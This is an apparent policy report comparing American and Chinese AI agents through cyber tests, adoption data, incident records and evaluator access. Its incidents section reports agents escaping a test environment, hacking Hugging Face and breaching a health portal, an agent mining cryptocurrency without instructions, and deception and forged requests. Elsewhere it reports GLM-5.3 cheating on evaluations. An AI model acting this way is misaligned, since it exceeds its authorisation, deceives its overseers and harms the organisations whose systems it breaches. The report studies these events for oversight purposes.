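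The versions on sale have their filters on, so a customer's agent might complete far fewer than 28.5 steps. The institutes reported no scores for those versions.

Tests of open-weight models more closely reflect what the public can use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the institutes' cyber tasks. CAISI tested the publicly available version of GLM-5.2 on ten ExploitBench tasks, and the model never refused. People who download a model can also weaken the refusals it learned in training. Someone without special access might therefore get more help with offensive cyber tasks from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

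Anthropic has made a similar argument about GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells Claude, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

### Results since August 2026

UK AISI planned to run its full set of tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but its blog listed no such results by 25 November. Most of the newer evidence is about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's cyber capability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

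Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index and estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI's four months. April's advance in capability may explain part of the difference. Mythos Preview had just appeared four months before GLM-5.3, while the best models six months before it were Opus 4.6 and its rivals. If GLM-5.3 falls between these two generations, a small change in its score could shift the estimated lag by two months.

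Anthropic's own tests support the shorter figure for exploit development. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain that difference. A third government institute, in Japan, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

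The US lead looks larger on longer exercises. The security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The fractions are not directly comparable because the scenarios were not identical, and the number completed "at least once" also rises with the number of attempts.

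GLM-5.3 also broke Irregular's rules by using code it remembered from training. In a test where the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in public software, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that these violations came from separate evaluations, so they do not explain the three completed scenarios. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

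### Networks without defenders

"The Last Ones" is easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network, an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms, and the designers made sure a path to the end exists. These conditions don't make the comparison unfair, since they are the same for every model, but they limit what it can measure. The best US models already average 28.5 of the 32 steps, so they can gain at most 3.5 more. A Chinese model that kept improving would appear to close the gap even if the American models were improving just as fast.

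The token limit may also hide part of the US lead. UK AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets and would probably get further with more than 100 million tokens.

UK AISI plans harder ranges with active monitoring and defences. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, that useful tests now probably need human defenders. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, so every model would have to face equally good defenders. But these tests would leave room to measure further progress. Even GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

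## Evidence from use, adoption and incidents

Evidence of agents' capability also comes from outside tests, including model downloads, API requests, products that companies build on the models, and cases where agents have broken into other organisations' systems. This evidence comes from real use, which benchmarks only imitate. But customers choose models for many reasons besides capability, and the public learns only about the incidents that somebody discloses.

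### Downloads

CAISI looked at downloads when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. A month after release, the model had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. The table also gives CAISI's scores on a coding test and a hacking test.

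| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | First-month downloads (Kimi K2 Thinking = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2% | 40.0% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4% | 16.7% | about 10 |
| gpt-oss | 42.6% | 49.5% | more than 20 |

R1 scored less than half as high as Kimi K2 Thinking on both tests but had about ten times the downloads. Publicity probably increased R1's downloads. The gpt-oss models probably gained downloads because the smaller one has only about 20 billion parameters, so many more people own a computer that can run it.

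Download counts leave out closed models, which include the strongest American ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the past year, according to a joint report that two US House committees published on 20 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives this figure, which measures China's share of open-weight downloads, not of all AI use.

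A download may also be only a trial. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. But a single download can also serve millions of people under another name. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, is built on DeepSeek V3.

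### Developer traffic

OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models, publishes data on where its traffic goes. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter's token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

The House committees warn that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because the data leave out companies that run a model on their own machines. But a company that uses only one developer's models has little need for a router, so the data also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

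A share of tokens can also differ greatly from a share of spending. The committees found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If closed models cost 30 times as much as open ones, open models with 60% of the tokens would receive less than 5% of the spending. If closed models cost ten times as much, open models would receive 13%. A model also gains token share if it needs more tokens to finish the same task.

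### Revenue and enterprise adoption

Revenue has the opposite bias because it leaves out free use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The House report says neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so none of this work appears in Alibaba's sales.

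High revenue is some evidence of quality when cheaper models are available. A customer who pays several times as much per token presumably expects better results on at least some tasks. The customer may also be paying for support, legal protection or a supplier that regulators trust, so the price difference alone doesn't show a difference in capability.

Enterprise adoption shows mainly that a model is good enough for a particular job. Airbnb doesn't need the best agent to answer a guest's question about a booking, and at its volume a small difference in cost adds up. Anysphere's use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is more relevant to agentic capability. The company built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on Kimi K2.5. This suggests that Kimi was a strong starting point, but Anysphere trained the model further, so Composer 2's success is partly due to that training.

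### Price, licence, language and regulation

Each of these measures can change while the model stays the same. The table gives the likely direct effects of four changes.

| Change | Downloads | Router traffic | Developer's revenue | Enterprise adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts its price | May fall, since renting access is cheaper | Rises | Rises or falls | Rises |
| The developer tightens the licence | Fall | Falls if hosts drop the model | May rise | Falls, mostly at large companies |
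| The developer translates its product and instructions | Rise | Rises | Rises | Rises in the new market |
| A government bans the model from its agencies | Hardly change | Hardly changes | Falls if agencies were customers | Falls among agencies and contractors |

Price already seems to drive much of the demand for Chinese models. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that the best American systems are still more capable on benchmarks, but Chinese developers increasingly win customers on cost. That price advantage can shrink even as the models improve. A staff writer noted in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Kimi K3 was cheaper than its American rivals but more expensive than earlier Chinese open models.

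Licences affect adoption because companies want to modify the models they use. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement could reduce adoption of a model even if it is stronger.

Language and access help explain the size of China's domestic services. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. American developers restrict access to their models from China, so many of these users have never had to choose between Doubao and ChatGPT.

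Government decisions can change which models people use faster than a new model release can. In 2026 the Trump administration took Claude Fable offline, an event discussed in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, and that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor also has another reason to switch, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models. Beijing may restrict use as well. The American think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models.

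### What the House committees found

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is a political document. The chairmen of the two committees, both Republicans, released it with 12 policy recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. The announcement ran under a headline saying that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Some of the report's evidence is in a classified annex.

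That doesn't make the evidence worthless. The committees obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere that nobody else had published. Their conclusions go further than this evidence does:

| Main evidence | Conclusion | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies' records, plus download and router data | American companies widely use Chinese models | Well for the existence of such use, poorly for its extent. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive" |
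| Prices, and a ranking with the best American open-weight model in tenth place | The United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative | Fairly well, but this is a gap in open models only |
| An advisory from three US security agencies | Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models | Well for the copying, poorly for how much of the progress it explains |
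| Chinese policy documents and state funding | Open release is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent | Partly, since developers have commercial reasons too |

Chinese start-ups gain investors and staff from the attention their open models attract. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that they also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models. Releasing the weights lets other companies supply the hardware.

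DoorDash's answers show how loosely "use" can be defined. According to Bot Mutiny, the company reported "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, but it counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. DoorDash therefore depends less on Chinese models than the committees' comparison with Huawei's network equipment suggests.

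### Capabilities taken from American models

The third conclusion draws on an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two other developers extracted billions of tokens from American models, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

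The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1's release early that year, so DeepSeek cannot have used it to train the original R1. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3.

The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, this data could have affected only the last weeks of training. Those weeks might still matter for agentic capability, because developers often teach tool use late in training.

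Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Moonshot allegedly extracted more than 3.4 million exchanges from Anthropic and MiniMax 13 million, both largely targeting agentic skills. It predicted that DeepSeek's use of Anthropic's models would have a negligible effect on V4. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a program can check and learns from its own attempts.

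According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reasoning is among the most expensive capabilities to develop, and a developer can avoid some of that cost by training on a stronger model's written reasoning, a form of distillation. Distillation therefore probably shortened the lag, but a count of tokens can't show by how many months.

An agent that learned to use a command line from Claude's outputs can still use one, so distillation is not a reason to discount what a model can do today. Distillation matters more for the forward-looking lag, because a developer that relies on a rival's outputs may find it easier to catch up than to take the lead.

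### Qian's argument about proxies

Qian argues that Americans often mistake China's other strengths for frontier capability. China has consistently been months behind on benchmarks, but people point to its talent, electricity and data as signs that it will catch up, or to its commercial success, open-weight models and diffusion (how widely people use AI) as signs that it is already winning. Qian says these claims tend to mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities, and to treat single examples as representative.

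Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 still did in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but it leaves out researchers who trained in China and never left, and they may matter more to a company like DeepSeek.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of China's consumption. Qian adds that China has less electricity per person, but this is less relevant because power is not divided equally among citizens. More importantly, electricity cannot replace advanced chips. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

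Developers in both countries train on largely the same internet data, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Recent gains have come increasingly from later training on specialised data, and China's industry for producing such data is still young.

The strongest counterargument is that use can create capability. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. In its summary, the commission adds that data from Chinese factories, robots and laboratories may build up into advantages that American developers cannot easily copy, even if they stay ahead on benchmarks.

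This depends on who receives the data. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba does not automatically see the conversations or learn where the model failed. Downloads therefore help a developer improve its models only when users publish their own improvements. The argument is stronger for services that Chinese companies host themselves and for robots in Chinese factories, though the benefit may take years and be limited to particular industries.

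Others who emphasise adoption are asking about dominance rather than capability. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that the dominant AI power may not be the one with the most powerful model. This could be true even if Qian is right about frontier capability, because a country could supply most of the world's AI while its best agents were six months behind.

### Incidents

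An incident can prove that an agent has a capability. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and in September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Unlike results from a cyber range, these incidents show that the agents could get into real systems that nobody had designed as a test.

No comparable Chinese case is publicly known. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry for *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. They found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. But Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had similar incidents, because they "might not be publicly reported".

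Reuters found at least 20 studies of agents that deceived people, copied themselves or tested boundaries. In one simulated tender, agents running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and the rate for American models was about the same. Developers have also reported a few cases from their own training. ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, connected to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it. DeepSeek said that agents in training had tried to forge user requests.

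Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encounter escapes like the American ones. This is plausible, but the timing can't confirm it. A foreign diplomat said that China's internet regulator told them in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading US rivals. If escapes depended only on capability, the Chinese equivalent of a July escape would be expected between October and January. A lack of reports before then would be consistent with Xu's explanation, but also with better containment or unreported escapes.

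Counting incidents is no help in ranking developers, because the number the public sees depends on detection and disclosure as well as on what happened. In this invented example, B's agents cause twice as many incidents as A's:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Share the developer detects | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those it discloses | 100% | 10% |
| Incidents the public hears about | 16 | 2 |

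A reader would conclude that A's agents caused eight times as many incidents. Outsiders usually don't know the figures in the first three rows, so they cannot correct the figure in the last. Reuters notes that Chinese companies face less public scrutiny and fewer calls from whistleblowing employees than American ones, which may lower their rate of disclosure. Victims can report an attack themselves, as Australia did, but only if they notice it and can identify the agent.

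Even complete incident records would not give a ranking of developers by capability. A developer that runs more agents, gives them more freedom or isolates them poorly will have more incidents, even with the same model. A more capable model might also cause fewer incidents if it stays within its instructions more reliably.

Misuse is also harder to trace when a model's weights are open. The House report describes breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that a person with those tools could break into banks, but not how much the model contributed. The developer of a closed model can search its own records for such attacks, but a developer has no records of what people do with downloaded weights on private machines.

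## Who can test which models

An outside evaluator can measure only what its access to a model allows. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights, but it needed a special version from OpenAI to test GPT-5.5 without filters. Developers therefore control much of what the public can learn about their agents. Most leading developers in the United States have made different choices about access from those in China.

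### Forms of access

| Form of access | What an evaluator can measure | Who grants it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers get it, including refusals, speed and price | The developer or a licensed host, to nearly anyone who pays | The developer or host, and sometimes a government |
| Downloaded weights | The model itself, including its internal workings and its behaviour after further training | The developer, by publishing the weights | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
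| Pre-release access | Capability and risks before the public can use the model | The developer, by agreement | The developer |
| Safeguards switched off | What the model could do if no filter blocked its requests | The developer, by agreement | The developer |
| Staff inside the company | Unreleased models, training records, internal tests and the company's own use of agents | The developer, by contract | The developer, within the contract's terms |

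An evaluator using a public interface sends requests and reads the answers like any other customer. The evaluator can score the product, but often can't tell whether an agent failed because of the model, a filter or a change on the server. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it avoided the developers' services and other companies' hosts. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

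An evaluator that downloads a model's weights can keep its tasks private, rerun the same version years later and retrain the model. It can also remove the refusals the model learned in training, though CAISI left them in place. But the weights don't include any filters a developer adds on its own servers, so CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 apply to privately run copies. Z.ai's own service may refuse more requests.

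The version tested before release may differ from the one customers later get. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested GPT-4 before its launch. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement that a reliable judgment of the model's risky capabilities would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training). Even when METR has early access, it publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public.

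CAISI and UK AISI get model versions without filters through voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to provide them. If one American developer supplied such a version and another did not, the second developer's model would probably refuse more cyber tasks and look weaker than it is.

### The gap between open and closed models

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight Chinese model in depth without asking its developer. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, and Z.ai could not have stopped it. An outsider can test a closed American flagship only in the form its developer offers, unless the developer grants more access.

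Closed Chinese models may get neither kind of in-depth test. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has no public weights, so an evaluator has to access it through Alibaba's service or a licensed host. Kimi K3 was in the same position when CAISI and UK AISI tested it, before Moonshot released the weights. Evaluators that refuse to send private tasks to a Chinese developer's servers can't run a held-out benchmark such as PortBench on a closed Chinese model.

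Evaluators that test only downloaded weights could overstate the American lead if more Chinese developers close their best models. For example, if a developer's closed model is ahead of its best open one by three months of American progress, these evaluators would overstate the developer's lag by three months.

Access also affects which faults become public. Outsiders can test an open model for weaknesses whenever they like, and CAISI has published results on how easily attackers can hijack Chinese agents or get past their refusals. A long list of known faults in open Chinese models may partly reflect how easy those models are to examine.

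American developers restrict access from China and keep the weights of their flagship models private, so a Chinese institute would struggle to repeat CAISI's comparison under equal conditions.

### How release dates distort the lag

Lags measured from release dates leave out how long each developer kept its model in-house. The lag between finished models is:

lag between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

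Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 2026 and announced it in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and it nearly matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits in Anthropic's tests. The lag on that skill is about four months if measured between the announcements. If measured from Anthropic's first internal use, it is about six months, minus the time that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before announcing it.

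Some models are never released. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the two models are equally capable, a public index will date that level of capability at least two months too late.

METR got an unusual view of unreleased models during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which it published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three recent ones. Anthropic had finished training one in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, but outsiders can't tell whether the model behind them is one of the three because METR used codenames.

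METR also had Anthropic's scores for unreleased models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could mean that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but he argues that the internal models rule this out.

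When progress speeds up, the same release delay leaves public models further behind internal ones. If a developer gains 14 index points a year and holds each model back for three months, its public models are 3.5 points behind its latest work. At 1.9 times that pace, they are nearly seven points behind.

The METR investigation covers only Anthropic, and a growth ratio doesn't show how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are compared with other developers' models. To adjust estimates of the American lead for unreleased models, an evaluator would also need to know what Chinese developers have not released.

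### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei in promising outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators might want such access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint (its last saved version) shortly before release. That is too late to catch problems that arise while the company uses the model internally, and it shows little about the company's procedures. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

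Embedded evaluators could also date capabilities more accurately. Testing a checkpoint from a known day in training would show when a developer reached a given score, regardless of when it released the model.

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot risk report went beyond ordinary testing by using internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. The 2026 arrangements add offices, company computers and direct access to internal systems. The terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

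| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
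| METR | OpenAI | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | Works within agreed access, resources and safety arrangements |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

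Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts of the report. The top tier, which METR has, adds the employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

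OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

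Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticised OpenAI's power to approve some of the evaluators' staff and choose whom they may interview. Transluce says the approval of its staff is a check on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies ordinarily screen visitors for these reasons, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a researcher it dislikes.

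Conversations with employees also depend on whether they feel safe to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive company information.

#### Redactions, time and money

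Even extensive access may produce little that outsiders can check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this project, which was separate from the embedded evaluations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

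METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Evaluators also need enough time. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They had only six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than people.

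The evaluators' funding also varies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

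#### Whether embedded evaluators could produce comparable scores

The current projects mostly examine safety, and each has its own scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This is a reasonable way to check one company's claims, but two companies can make different claims, and a report that confirms both would not show which has the more capable agents.

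Transluce's staff will work with at least one internal-only model, but under its terms they can publish results only on released models. The public will therefore get no scores from Transluce for the models that current indices miss.

METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle run the same tasks on unreleased models from both. It would need each company's permission to publish the scores, and it would have to use the same scaffold and token budget for all the models. A score reveals less about how a company built a model than training records do, but the company might still consider the score commercially sensitive.

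### Tests across countries and companies

Evaluators outside the United States have also compared American and Chinese models. In *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hong Kong ranked 37 models released by mid-September 2025, including closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. Human graders scored the answers in random order after practising on three responses to each new type of question.

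| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with text and images | GPT-5 (Thinking): 91 | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking): 85 |
| Olympiad problems | GPT-5 (Thinking): 48 | Qwen 3 (Thinking) and Step R1-V-Mini: 28 |

Like CAISI, the laboratory found American models ahead, but by six points on one test and 20 on the other, so even a single laboratory's results don't give one figure for the gap. Its agreement with CAISI is useful because the University of Hong Kong has no obvious interest in an American lead, and the study tested reasoning in Chinese, where Chinese developers might expect an advantage.

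But the ranking is weak evidence of how capable the models are as agents, because they answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks with tools. Jiang and colleagues also list one model only as "Kimi", so it is unclear which version they tested.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed Chinese and American models for risks such as cyber attacks and self-replication, and placed them in green, yellow or red zones. These zones are useful for deciding on safeguards, but they can't be used to measure how far one model lags behind another, because two models in the yellow zone may be many months apart.

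An international network of government AI institutes, including those of the United States and Britain, shares test methods through joint exercises. Several institutes run the same tasks and compare results, and one exercise in 2025 covered agents. The exercises are mainly about how to test, so they don't produce a ranking of developers, but they could show how much a score changes when a different institute runs the test. China was not a founding member of the network.

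In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed. The tests covered behaviour such as deception, compliance with harmful requests and invented facts, not how well agents complete work. If each company also ran its own agentic capability tests on both companies' models, readers could see whether each company's tests favoured its own models.

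An American and a Chinese evaluator could do the same. CAISI and the Hong Kong laboratory both tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek models in 2025, but separately and on different tasks, so neither set of results can confirm the other. A joint test could start with open-weight models from both countries, because each side could run identical copies on its own machines. This would show whether their methods give similar results before they tried to negotiate access to closed models.

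### What the new duties and promises would produce

By late 2026 developers and governments had made several commitments to outside scrutiny, but most would produce reports on a single company's conduct.

| Duty or promise | Legally binding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only through each company's contracts | Reports on one company's models and safety claims |
| White House accord | No | Reports on each company's internal controls |
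| EU power to evaluate models | Yes, for models on the EU market | Comparable scores, if the EU used the same tests for every developer |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Yes | Compliance reports |
| US-China AI dialogue | No | Talks and possibly information about incidents |

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI counts its embedded evaluations towards this pledge and describes them as assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor can confirm that a company has such controls without measuring how capable its agents are, so two companies could both pass even if one's best agent were a year behind the other's. Audits under Illinois law would have the same limitation if they check only whether a company follows its safety rules.

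OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Common rules like these would make evaluators' reports easier to trust, but comparing capability would also require common tasks and scoring.

The EU's power is the most promising of these for comparing developers in different countries. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. The law applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, so it could cover closed models from the United States and China. But the Commission can use this power only to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and it doesn't have to test every developer the same way or publish a ranking. A Chinese developer could also avoid evaluation by not offering its model in the EU.

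In September 2026, the United States and China, whose developers matter most to the comparison, agreed to a dialogue. The United States also announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. Officials could use the talks to agree on a small set of tasks that evaluators in both countries would run, though neither the dialogue nor the channel is a testing programme.
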